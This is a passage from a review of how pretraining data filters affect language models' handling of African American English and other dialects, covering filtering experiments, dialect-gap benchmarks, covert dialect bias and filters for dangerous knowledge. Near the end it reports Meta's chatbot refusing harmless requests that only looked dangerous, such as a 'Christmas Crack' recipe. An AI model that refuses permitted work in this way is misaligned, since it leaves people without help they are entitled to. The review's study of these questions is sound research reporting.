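All of this assumes that the model learns perfectly from the remaining text. A real model may need a minimum amount of dialect text to learn a construction at all, in which case the damage could exceed the upper limit.

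### If filtering stops paying

The larger the corpus, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a one-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models reached this point sooner. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that an unfiltered corpus of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to outperform its RefinedWeb version. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

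If developers stopped filtering for quality, the dialect's share of their corpora would return to its share of the crawled web. That share is tiny, but it amounts to a lot of text. If 28% of the 240 trillion tokens are English and 0.1% of those are African American English, the dialect accounts for about 67 billion tokens, more than three times the C4 text that Li and colleagues used to train a whole model.

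This result may not lead to that outcome, for several reasons. The largest sample in the experiments was 10 billion tokens, or 1/24,000 of the full collection, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. The experiments also used web pages from before 2023, and the web now contains more machine-written text. Finally, many companies want small models that are cheap to run, and small models benefit most from filters.

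The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and answered some easy benchmark questions, but they did not check whether the unfiltered models produced more abusive text. A developer might drop its quality filter but still keep a filter for toxicity or dangerous knowledge, for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores.

The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts, all of which resemble what filters keep. Models trained on unfiltered text still scored better, and they would probably do so sooner on dialect, which filters tend to remove.

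### Six corpora, one model design

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) included African American English in its tests. The researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus: C4, its multi-year successor mC4, RefinedWeb, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma. They kept everything else as similar as they could, including the vocabulary and the ordering of the text. They removed any training page that contained a passage from the tests, then measured perplexity on 546 kinds of text, including tweets that a dialect-alignment classifier had labelled African American or White-aligned.

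Ranking the corpora by perplexity on those tweets does not isolate the effect of the filters, because the corpora differ in many other ways. Dolma contains 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts, and The Pile has film subtitles and chat logs, while C4 is a single month of web pages. A model trained on Reddit posts may predict tweets better regardless of how its developers filtered their web pages. The final scores can also be unrepresentative. The RedPajama model's perplexity on the tweets jumped at the last checkpoint, possibly because its training had just been unstable.

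The clearest evidence about filters in *Paloma* comes from scientific papers rather than dialects. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from RedPajama, which still contain LaTeX, the code that scientists use to format equations. Its perplexity was 14 on a similar set of papers with less of this code. C4's rules delete every page that contains a curly bracket, and LaTeX is full of them. The model could evidently handle scientific writing, but not in a format that was almost absent from its training data.

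In that example, a filter severely hurt a model's performance on one form of a text but not its knowledge of the subject. The effect on dialect must be much milder, because African American English is far closer to mainstream English than LaTeX is to prose, and no filter removes it as completely. Magnusson and colleagues also found that some models got worse at certain kinds of text the longer they trained. In one case involving mC4, they suspect its filters had blocked words common in discussions of dating and sexuality.

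Larger models don't improve evenly either. In Pythia, a family of models trained on The Pile, the version with 7 billion parameters had lower perplexity than the one with 1 billion on every kind of text tested. Yet on the tweets, the smaller model was better at predicting 32% of the distinct vocabulary entries, the highest share for any source. For those entries, it did better on the African American tweets 77.6% of the time and on the White-aligned tweets 71.3% of the time. Many of the entries are rare, so some of this is noise. But about 5% of vocabulary entries account for half of a typical perplexity score, so the score can improve while a model gets worse at many of a dialect's less common words.

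### An experiment that could settle it

*Dolma* comes close to the comparison needed. Its developers trained pairs of 1.2-billion-parameter models, on up to 150 billion tokens each, that differed in only one filter. An appendix plots the models' perplexity on African American English tweets and on samples of English from several countries. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model understands a question, and the developers chose their filters mainly by scores on eight standard benchmarks. On those benchmarks, C4's rule against text without end punctuation did better alone than C4's full set of rules. That rule marked 22.7% of the characters for removal, and it is the one most likely to catch writing that resembles text messages.

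A decisive experiment would start from one pool of lightly filtered web text and train a model on each of these versions:

| Training text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| English check only | the starting point |
| Word list added | the effect of blocking words |
| Toxicity classifier added | the effect of removing apparent abuse |
| Quality classifier added | the effect of preferring certain kinds of writing |
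| As much text removed at random | the effect of simply having less text |
| Quality classifier, with dialect pages put back | how much of any harm comes from losing those pages |

The version trained on filtered data with the dialect pages restored matters because a filter changes many things at once. If a quality classifier makes a model worse at African American English and restoring those pages doesn't help, the cause is probably the loss of conversational text in general.

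Each model would then answer the same questions in African American English and mainstream English, with speakers of the dialect writing or checking the questions. The result of interest is how much the filter changes the dialect gap:

D = (M_filtered − A_filtered) − (M_unfiltered − A_unfiltered)

where M and A are accuracy in mainstream and African American English. Suppose that a filter raises M from 60% to 64% and A from 56% to 58%. D is 2 points, so the gap has grown, although speakers of the dialect also have a better model than before. Whether that counts as harm is partly a question of values, so the researchers should report all four numbers and not only D.

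Reliably detecting a D of 2 points would take about 8,000 question pairs if the two versions of a question get different marks a fifth of the time. For small models, researchers could instead measure perplexity on matched sentences, one construction at a time.

The researchers should also test the same models for harmful output, or the experiment would show only the drawbacks of filtering. Speakers of both varieties should judge the output, because a toxicity classifier's own bias would affect the grades. The researchers should then repeat every test after giving all the models the same later training, because that training can change which model looks better. In Li and colleagues' results, the model that looked worse before detoxification looked better afterwards.

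Computing power is not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that scale, training six versions three times each would take less than 3,500 chip-hours. Mohri and colleagues used more than 20,000 chip-hours on a newer chip.

Finding enough dialect text is harder. In a corpus of 20 billion tokens, a share of 0.1% is only 20 million tokens, and the effect of removing some of them might be too small to detect. Researchers could copy Li and colleagues' design, raise the dialect's share in steps, and use the resulting curve to estimate how much each filter harms the model's performance on the dialect. Before word-list filtering, C4 had 447,032 pages labelled African American English. At about 500 tokens a page, with 42% of the labels correct, these would supply about 94 million tokens of dialect. That is enough for a share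 of about 0.5%, provided that someone can separate the real dialect from mislabelled pages such as lists of rappers' names.

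## The dialect gap in current models and how far training data explains it

Until someone runs an experiment like that, most of the evidence comes from asking finished models the same questions in two varieties of English.

### Questions rewritten by speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing benchmarks. The resulting test, ReDial, covers programming, mathematics, logic and planning (for example, working out how long a set of jobs will take if some can run at the same time). The speakers checked that one another's versions sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no number or condition had been left out.

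The team tested models between September and December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 83.2% of the mainstream questions right and 71.6% of the African American English ones. When told to reason step by step, it got 82.6% and 78.4%. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering even when it isn't told to. It got 89.2% and 86.6%.

Most of GPT-4o's 12-point gap came from planning questions. The model answered 141 fewer questions correctly in the dialect, and 113 of those were among the 240 planning questions. On the other 976 questions, the gap was about 3 points. Step-by-step reasoning cut the loss on planning questions from 113 answers to 24. The 12-point figure therefore describes one model on one mix of questions in 2024 and would be a poor estimate of the dialect gap in general.

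Some of the errors came from how people phrase instructions in the dialect. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. Code with the wrong function name fails an automatic test even if the rest works. Asking models to restate a question in mainstream English before answering usually improved their scores but did not close the gap, and it made the answers longer and therefore more expensive.

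Lin and colleagues included Microsoft's Phi-3 models, whose developers used carefully designed "textbook" data, to see how heavy curation affects the dialect gap. The gaps were 4.6, 5.9 and 10.9 points for three Phi-3 models, 0.9 to 6.6 points for three of Meta's Llama models, and 8.3 and 11.4 points for two Mistral models. These results don't clearly show that curated data widens the gap, but the model families differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't rule it out.

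The researchers also tested whether models do worse on the dialect only because it is harder to predict. They added typos to the mainstream questions until these had higher perplexity than the African American English versions. The larger models still did better on the misspelled text than on dialect text of similar perplexity, so perplexity does not fully account for the dialect's difficulty.

### Questions rewritten by rules

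Hiring speakers is expensive, so many researchers generate dialect text with software instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to mainstream sentences. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The rules come from eWAVE, a database where linguists have recorded the grammar of varieties of English around the world.

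The study covered six varieties and three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. With African American English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 2.3 on MMLU. With Singaporean English, it fell by 3.1, 1.6 and 2.8 points.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger reduction, of up to 20%, but this figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in mainstream English. The table shows how much this restriction matters on MMLU, with changes in percentage points.

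| Variety | GPT-4o-mini, all rewritten questions | GPT-4o-mini, only those first answered correctly | Gemma 2B, all rewritten questions | Gemma 2B, only those first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English | −1.7 | −7.6 | −0.1 | −16.9 |
| African American English | −2.3 | −7.7 | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Indian English | −2.7 | −9.2 | +0.6 | −18.7 |
| Singaporean English | −2.8 | −11.2 | 0.0 | −21.6 |

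Google's small Gemma model lost 21.6 points on the stricter measure and nothing on the other. It got only 34.1% of the mainstream English questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 341 right in mainstream English. In Singaporean English it would get 74 of those wrong but 74 others right, so its total would stay the same. The stricter measure shows a drop because it includes only the questions the model got right in mainstream English.

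The researchers chose this measure because a model that can answer a question in only one variety clearly serves speakers of other varieties worse. The measure is reasonable for a strong model, but a weak model changes many of its answers after any rewording. Rewording the questions within mainstream English would have shown how many answers change for reasons unrelated to dialect.

The same study tested the rules one at a time. Three of them caused much of the drop in performance: using "it" for "there" (as in "it's a bank on the corner"), dropping the copula before a noun ("she a doctor"), and using "y'all" for "you". On the questions where it applied, each of these three alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop from the full set of dialect rules. Dropping "the" rarely mattered. If a few constructions cause most of the errors, a developer might be able to fix them with a modest number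 of well-chosen training examples.

### Whether the rules exaggerate

Rule-based text probably overstates the gap. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, including linguists, to rate how common eWAVE's grammatical features are in their own varieties. Their ratings matched the database for only 34% of the features. They found text made by applying the rules directly to be exaggerated and often antiquated, with one Irish example containing "thou". Multi-VALUE also uses rare features more often than speakers do, because its makers wanted to stress-test models.

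But when Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same questions, models lost less accuracy on the rule-generated versions than on the ones speakers had written, even when the rules were applied as heavily as possible. Speakers change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar. One, for example, replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", which no grammatical rule would produce.

These findings are compatible, since rule-based text can contain too much unusual grammar and too little of a dialect's other features. The findings also concern different varieties. Oh and colleagues studied nine national varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English, but not African American English. The direct comparison suggests that rule-based tests understate the gap for African American English, though they may well overstate it for Indian English.

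When speakers rewrite a question in their dialect, a looser phrase such as "wrap it up" may be less precise than the original, which would make the question harder for anyone. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from the rewriting by having speakers of the dialect answer both versions.

### The gap in newer models

Yang repeated the ReDial test in 2026 on newer models, after removing duplicates, correcting errors and turning the questions into multiple choice. These are the results when the models reasoned before answering:

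| Model | Mainstream English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3, smaller model | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3, larger model | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3, smaller model | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3, larger model | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
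| Gemma 3, smaller model | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of these questions wrong in mainstream English and 12.0% wrong in African American English. Because the model makes few mistakes on these questions, this 3-point gap means a speaker of the dialect would see about a third more errors. On the planning questions, the error rate nearly doubled, from 3.6% to 7.1%.

These figures show that the gap still existed in GPT-5.5, but because the test changed, they don't measure how much it has shrunk since GPT-4o.

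### Tokens and spelling

One possible cause is tokenization, which splits text into the units a model processes. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from large collections of text, so a common mainstream spelling may have its own token while a dialect spelling needs several. In Yang's example, "building" can be one token, while "buildin'" may become three. In a set of paired tweets, African American English took about seven more tokens per hundred words.

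The number of extra tokens is small, and there is reason to doubt that they cause many wrong answers. In Yang's tests, text converted by rules into Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than mainstream English. Yet Singaporean English lowered accuracy more than African American English did in the study of BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU.

Yang also tested the idea directly by feeding nine open models the ReDial questions one character at a time, so that "buildin'" and "building" were split in the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, which is about what chance would produce. Uneven splitting when a model reads a question therefore doesn't explain the gap. It could still have mattered during training, because all nine models learned English with an ordinary tokenizer.

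### What the gradients show

Yang then looked at how a model would learn from each version of a question. During training, software calculates a gradient for each piece of text, which is a list of numbers giving how much each of the model's weights should change. The similarity of two gradients g₁ and g₂ is

sim(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

A value of 1 means the two texts would change the model's weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. If a model treated dialect as only a change of form, the same question in two dialects should give very similar gradients.

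Across nine models, paired questions in dialect and mainstream English had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in mainstream English. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. The gradient comes from predicting every token in a text, including its spelling and function words, so it reflects wording at least as much as meaning, and even two unrelated maths problems share a good deal of wording. Deleting 15% of the characters in a mainstream question gave a similarity of 0.36, almost the same as rewriting it in the dialect, and alternating capital and small letters gave 0.29. A text's gradient may also differ because the text can teach a model something that mainstream pages do not, which would be an argument for keeping dialect in a corpus. The difference alone doesn't show that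 the text is hard to learn from.

Dialect and random noise differ more clearly in their effect on accuracy. Rewriting ReDial in African American English lowered model accuracy by about 3.1 points, while random character changes and machine translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Models seem to handle misspellings better than a consistent variety of English. This comparison also depends on how well the rewritten questions preserve the original meaning, which typos rarely change.

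### How much of this comes from pretraining

Yang's results support the view that part of the gap exists by the end of pretraining. The gradient tests used nine base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. All nine predicted African American English less well than mainstream English. Their loss was 0.56 higher on average, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high (e^0.56).

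Later training doesn't appear to correct this reliably. Yang tested ten reward models by giving them the same correct answer to both versions of a question. Taken together, the models favoured mainstream English on programming questions and African American English on logic and planning, with no significant preference in maths. All the differences were small. When words were scored on their own, those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the mainstream texts. Mire and colleagues had found a more consistent preference for mainstream English, but their texts were not reasoning problems, and Yang's results suggest that the preference depends on the subject.

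A gap in base models may have causes other than filtering. Dialect text may be scarce online, and writers spell the dialect in many ways, which makes the next word harder to predict even for a model trained on plenty of it. Yang's results trace part of the problem to pretraining, but they don't show what filtering contributed, because Yang trained no models.

### Places, pages and performance

If training data explains the gap, models should do better on varieties with more text. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested how well two older model families, OPT and BLOOM, predicted English tweets from 927 places. To keep the topics similar, they built samples of 250 tweets, with each tweet containing a different word from a fixed list, such as "money" or "school". They measured a model's perplexity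 on each place's tweets in standard deviations from the world average, so a negative score means the model predicts that place's English better than average.

With the largest OPT model tested, the United States scored −1.17, the United Kingdom −0.84, Nigeria 0.22, India 1.06 and Malaysia 1.38. The ranking was largely the same for both model families.

The amount each country publishes is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't fit the details well. India had about a hundred times as many pages as Nigeria in the 2021 sample of C4, yet OPT predicted Nigerian tweets better than Indian ones. Where pages are hosted may distort those counts, and OPT was trained on a different corpus. Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between the gap and a country's population, its wealth per person or a city's international air traffic. They could not check the most obvious explanation,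 each country's share of the training text, because nobody has documented which countries that text came from.

Perplexity also can't separate grammar from local knowledge. A tweet that names a Delhi neighbourhood or switches into Hindi would raise perplexity even if its English were mainstream. China scored −0.04, far better than India, although English plays a much larger role in public life in India. Perhaps people who tweet in English from China write a more international variety, or mix in fewer local words.

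Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, found that translation and speech recognition systems did better on dialects whose vocabulary was closer to the standard variety. For translation into English, the correlation between vocabulary similarity and performance was 0.69, and the size of the speaker population had no significant effect. The study covered dialects of languages such as Arabic, Finnish and Malay, but not English. Judged by vocabulary similarity, African American English should fare relatively well, since it shares most of its vocabulary with mainstream English.

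They also added dialect data to two translation systems, in thirty different amounts. More Vernacular Malay data improved one system quickly and the other very little. More Low German data improved translation into English, but translation into Low German remained poor. Understanding a dialect and producing it evidently require different amounts of data, and perhaps different kinds.

The type of training data mattered too. Training speech recognisers on scripted recordings in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil helped them almost only with scripted speech, and sometimes made them worse at conversational speech. If text behaves similarly, adding dialect song lyrics to a corpus may do little to help a model answer a dialect speaker's question about a tax form.

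### Whether larger models close the gap

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that average test scores can improve steadily while some groups fall behind, so the averages don't show whether the dialect gap shrinks as models grow. The researchers propose tracking the gap itself as training grows, and used 255 models to do so.

A simple version of the mathematics shows what has to happen for a gap to close. Suppose that the loss on each variety falls as a power of the training compute C:

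mainstream loss = A × C^(−a)

dialect loss = B × C^(−b)

ratio of dialect to mainstream loss = (B / A) × C^(a − b)

If a and b are equal, the model improves on both varieties and the ratio of their losses stays the same. The ratio falls only if b is larger, meaning the model improves faster on the dialect. With invented values of 0.05 for a and 0.06 for b, a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the dialect loss from 20% above the mainstream loss to about 15% above it, so closing the gap this way could take a very long time.

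Held and colleagues trained their models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest commercial training runs use millions of times more, so trends from these smaller models might not continue at that scale.

Yang's results on finished models show no consistent effect of model size on the dialect gap. The gap was narrower for the larger model in the Gemma, Llama and GPT families, but wider in Qwen. In base models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the difference in loss stayed between 0.47 and 0.66.

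The answer also depends on how one measures the gap. The smaller Llama model's gap is 5.7 points and GPT-5.5's is 3.1. But the Llama model makes so many mistakes in both varieties that its error rate is only 13% higher in the dialect, while GPT-5.5's is 35% higher. Better models still help speakers of African American English in absolute terms, and GPT-5.5 answers their questions far more accurately than the smaller Llama model answers questions in either variety.

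### Adding dialect text to a trained model

A more direct test of the role of data is to train a model on more dialect text and see what changes. *DiaLLM* did this in 2026 with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It continued pretraining each model on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, followed by ordinary instruction training. It then tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which uses rules to rewrite GLUE's questions in African American English.

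| Stage | Llama: mainstream | Llama: dialect | Qwen: mainstream | Qwen: dialect | Gemma: mainstream | Gemma: dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.9 | 43.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| After the added text | 46.6 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 42.3 |
| After instruction training | 49.3 | 43.8 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The added text made all three models worse on both tests. The gap between the tests narrowed, from 9.7 to 7.8 points for Llama, for example, but only because the mainstream scores fell more than the dialect scores, so a smaller gap alone does not show that a model has improved.

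Instruction training recovered some of the loss, and Qwen ended with a higher score on the dialect questions than it started with. It also scored higher on them than on the mainstream questions, which suggests that the two tests are not perfectly matched.

Results were mixed on tests closer to the added text. Qwen got better at recognising sentiment and sarcasm in British, Indian and Australian English, and its sarcasm score rose from 37.5 to 42.8. Llama's sarcasm score fell slightly, and Gemma's fell from 34.4 to 12.5.

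This is weak evidence against keeping dialect in pretraining. Twenty million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, and training on a small, unusual collection can weaken a model's other abilities. Much of the corpus is formal, such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, and it is organised by country, so it is a poor source of African American English. A control model trained on 20 million more tokens of mainstream text would have shown how much of the damage came from the extra training itself. The results do suggest that developers can't easily repair a dialect gap by adding a small amount of dialect text at the end of training.

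The added text did not make the models write in dialect either. Their answers contained almost no dialect features until the developers fine-tuned the models on responses that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Excluding ties, annotators judged the fine-tuned model more dialectal than an ordinary chatbot version of Llama in 84% of comparisons for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English.

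Using more dialect features did not make the writing more convincing. The developers tried three further training methods, two of which rewarded the model for using features from eWAVE. Language-model judges rated the model that used the most features as the least dialectal of the three. One Indian English answer began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Oh and colleagues' annotators said that, for some varieties, up to 90% of eWAVE's features are inappropriate in a model's replies, even when people use them in speech. Some speakers may therefore want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

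### Understanding a dialect and judging its speakers

A model can understand a question in African American English and still associate the person who wrote it with bad traits. Yang cites Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King's *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) for evidence that chatbots can show this prejudice covertly even when they show none openly. Tests such as ReDial would not detect this prejudice, because they only check whether an answer is right.

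*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found raised negative associations with African American English in ten open models. It adapted a method that sociolinguists developed in the 1960s, in which listeners hear one person say the same thing in different accents and rate the speaker. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers replaced the recordings with 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties. They then measured how strongly each model linked the writer to words such as "reliable" or "shady".

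The four varieties were mainstream American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Earlier work had compared only the first two, so it was unclear whether models were responding to the speaker's race or to the dialect's low prestige. Including two Nigerian varieties, one more prestigious than the other, helps separate these explanations. The models linked different varieties with different stereotypes, so the problem is more specific than a general bias against unfamiliar English.

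Chowdhury Abdullah, one of the researchers, says in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) that the bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its output will miss it. This also limits what the study can show about harm, because the researchers measured associations rather than decisions about real tenants, and a landlord's software might never act on those probabilities.

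More dialect text in pretraining would not necessarily reduce this prejudice. A model's output can be biased against a dialect only if the model recognises it, and current models already do. Yang identified the variety of a question from a model's internal activity with at least 99% accuracy. The content of the added pages would matter more than their number. Native speakers judged about a quarter of the dialect texts they saw in C4 to be stereotyping, and restoring more pages like those could strengthen the associations. Speakers' ordinary writing about work, family or cooking might weaken them.

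## What developers choose to remove, keep or label

Developers have to decide what to do with harmful text without a decisive experiment to guide them. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models to find out what developers had done. Some early developers relied on sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, and did not filter for harm. Later ones collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, trained quality or toxicity classifiers, wrote word lists and rules, blocked whole websites, or had people help choose the text. The developers of four models, including Google's Gemini, mainly cite their own safety policies. For ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the survey found no mention of a harm filter.

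Developers now disclose less than they used to. Google's engineers published the code that produced C4, but a few years later the company's Gemma developers wrote only that they had used heuristics and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several other leading companies mention filtering harmful text, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how much. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

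For most of the models people use, outsiders can't calculate a removal rate for any dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier name *Dolma* as a notable exception, because its developers checked how their toxicity classifier treated different kinds of English.

### Text about a group and text in its dialect

Besides surveying reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web text that named people listed in Wikidata. They conclude that harm filters make vulnerable groups more underrepresented. Their results support this for women. Across the two word lists and three toxicity classifiers, women lost a larger share of their mentions than men of the same origin in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other. But people of post-colonial origin lost a larger share than Westerners of the same gender in only three of ten.

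Some of these differences are based on very few sentences. Perspective removed 0.11% of the mentions of post-colonial women, or about six in an average sample of 5,292. Subject matter explains part of the gap between women and men, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor".

Two quality classifiers, modelled on GPT-3's, had the opposite effect on gender. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It also kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter (0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26). This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues' models became more toxic after quality filtering.

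The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful, so a developer's choice of classifier affects what counts as harmful. The classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649 sentences. Profanity-check, a free tool that the developers of The Pile used, flagged only 35.8% of those sentences.

None of this measures dialect. A filter could keep every biography of Toni Morrison and delete every post like the Memphis blogger's, and this benchmark would show no loss, because the people in those posts are not in Wikidata.

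### Leaving toxic text in

Meta kept toxic text in the training data for its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers did no additional filtering because they wanted the model to be useful for more tasks, including recognising hate speech, and expected it to need fewer examples during safety training. They also wanted to avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" that heavy filtering can cause.

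By Meta's measure, the data contained little toxic text to leave in. A classifier gave about 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or more. However, each document's score was an average across its lines, so a long page with a few vicious lines would still count as clean.

Meta then relied on later training to make the chatbot safe, using safe answers that people wrote and their choices of the safest among several answers. The table shows the share of outputs from Meta's models and two competitors that counted as toxic on ToxiGen, a test about minority groups.

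| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32% | 16.33% |

The results after training are strong evidence that a developer can keep toxic text in the corpus and still release a chatbot that rarely produces it. The evidence is weaker for Meta's other expectation, that models trained on less heavily filtered text would need fewer safety examples. Meta's developers say this was the case but give no figures. Li and colleagues' later experiments with 4chan posts also suggest it.

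Later training has its own drawbacks. As Meta added safety examples, its chatbot refused more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, though it still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The developers noticed that words such as "bomb" could confuse the model, and filtering by word list leads to much the same mistake. Detoxifying GPT-2 after training also damaged its African American English more than its mainstream English, so moving detoxification to a later stage doesn't necessarily protect the dialect.

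It's also unclear how much dialect Meta's decision saved. *Dolma* infers that Meta probably used a language detector with a cutoff of 0.5, which could have removed some dialect before toxicity was considered. Meta counted identity words in its corpus. Among documents that mentioned race or ethnicity, for example, 20.7% contained "European" and 11.5% contained "African". But those counts don't measure which dialects of English the documents were written in.

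### Blocking sites and counting words

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta excluded harmful and adult sites using domain lists, and counted banned words to find adult sites the lists had missed. *Toxicity of the Commons* also reports that Llama 3's developers blocked listed web addresses, but Stranisci and Hardmeier report that they detected toxic text without removing it. Both accounts could be right if Meta blocked the worst sites and only labelled toxic text on the rest.

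Requiring several banned words before deleting a page is much less strict than C4's rule, which deletes a page at the first match. A filter that required five matches would almost always keep Ruth's 2,000-word essay from the earlier example, and would keep Denise's about 98% of the time. The retention ratio would rise from 0.30 to 0.98, and the filter would still remove a pornographic page with dozens of matches.

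The five-match cutoff is invented, and the improvement would be smaller in practice because swear words cluster. Song lyrics would still be at risk of removal, but a developer could make this change to an old word list in an afternoon.

### Labels instead of deletion

Google labeled a subset of the training data for PaLM 2, released in 2023. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, its developers used a fixed version of Perspective to create control tokens, which are markers placed before a text to show how toxic it seems.

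During training, the model reads the marker first and then predicts the text as usual. It learns that certain words tend to follow the "toxic" marker and others the "clean" one. When someone uses the finished model, the developer's software can put the "clean" marker at the start, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training. In symbols, the model learns both parts of

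p(text) = p(clean) × p(text | clean) + p(toxic) × p(text | toxic)

and the developer then asks it to write only from p(text | clean). A filter would have taught it that part alone.

Labeling pages instead of removing them helps a model read dialect more than it helps it write dialect. The model still trains on dialect pages that a biased classifier marked as toxic, so it can learn what habitual "be" means. But its writing under the "clean" marker will reflect the classifier's bias. In the earlier invented example of a toxicity filter with a retention ratio of 0.78, a model imitating only the "clean" pages would write in dialect about 0.78 times as often as in mainstream English.

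The model may also learn to treat dialect itself as a sign of toxicity, because dialect pages in that example would carry the "toxic" marker more than four times as often as mainstream ones. A user who types in African American English after a "clean" marker would also give the model a combination it saw less often in training. PaLM 2's developers labelled only some of their data, which might reduce both effects, since the model also learned from text with no marker.

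Labelling works badly for dangerous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model still learns what the labelled text contains, and a user who gets around the safeguards may be able to extract it. This is a serious objection if the text explains how to culture a pathogen, but it matters much less for insults, because most people can write those without help.

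Developers could also label song lyrics, for example, so that a model can learn from them without treating them as everyday speech.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Since about 2025, developers have also begun describing filters aimed at a single dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed text related to biological threats. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before releasing the model in October 2026.

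| Filter | Text removed | Score on the dangerous subject | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 8.42% of pretraining documents | fell to chance in one test format | no loss observed |
| Chen and colleagues | no figure given | fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | no significant loss |
| Moonshot | no figure in press coverage | fell from 90.5% to 81.0% | no comparison in press coverage |

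O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the strong version of their filter, they deleted every flagged document. In a weaker version, they sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

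Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested their knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Multiple choice was a poor test because always picking the longest answer got 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

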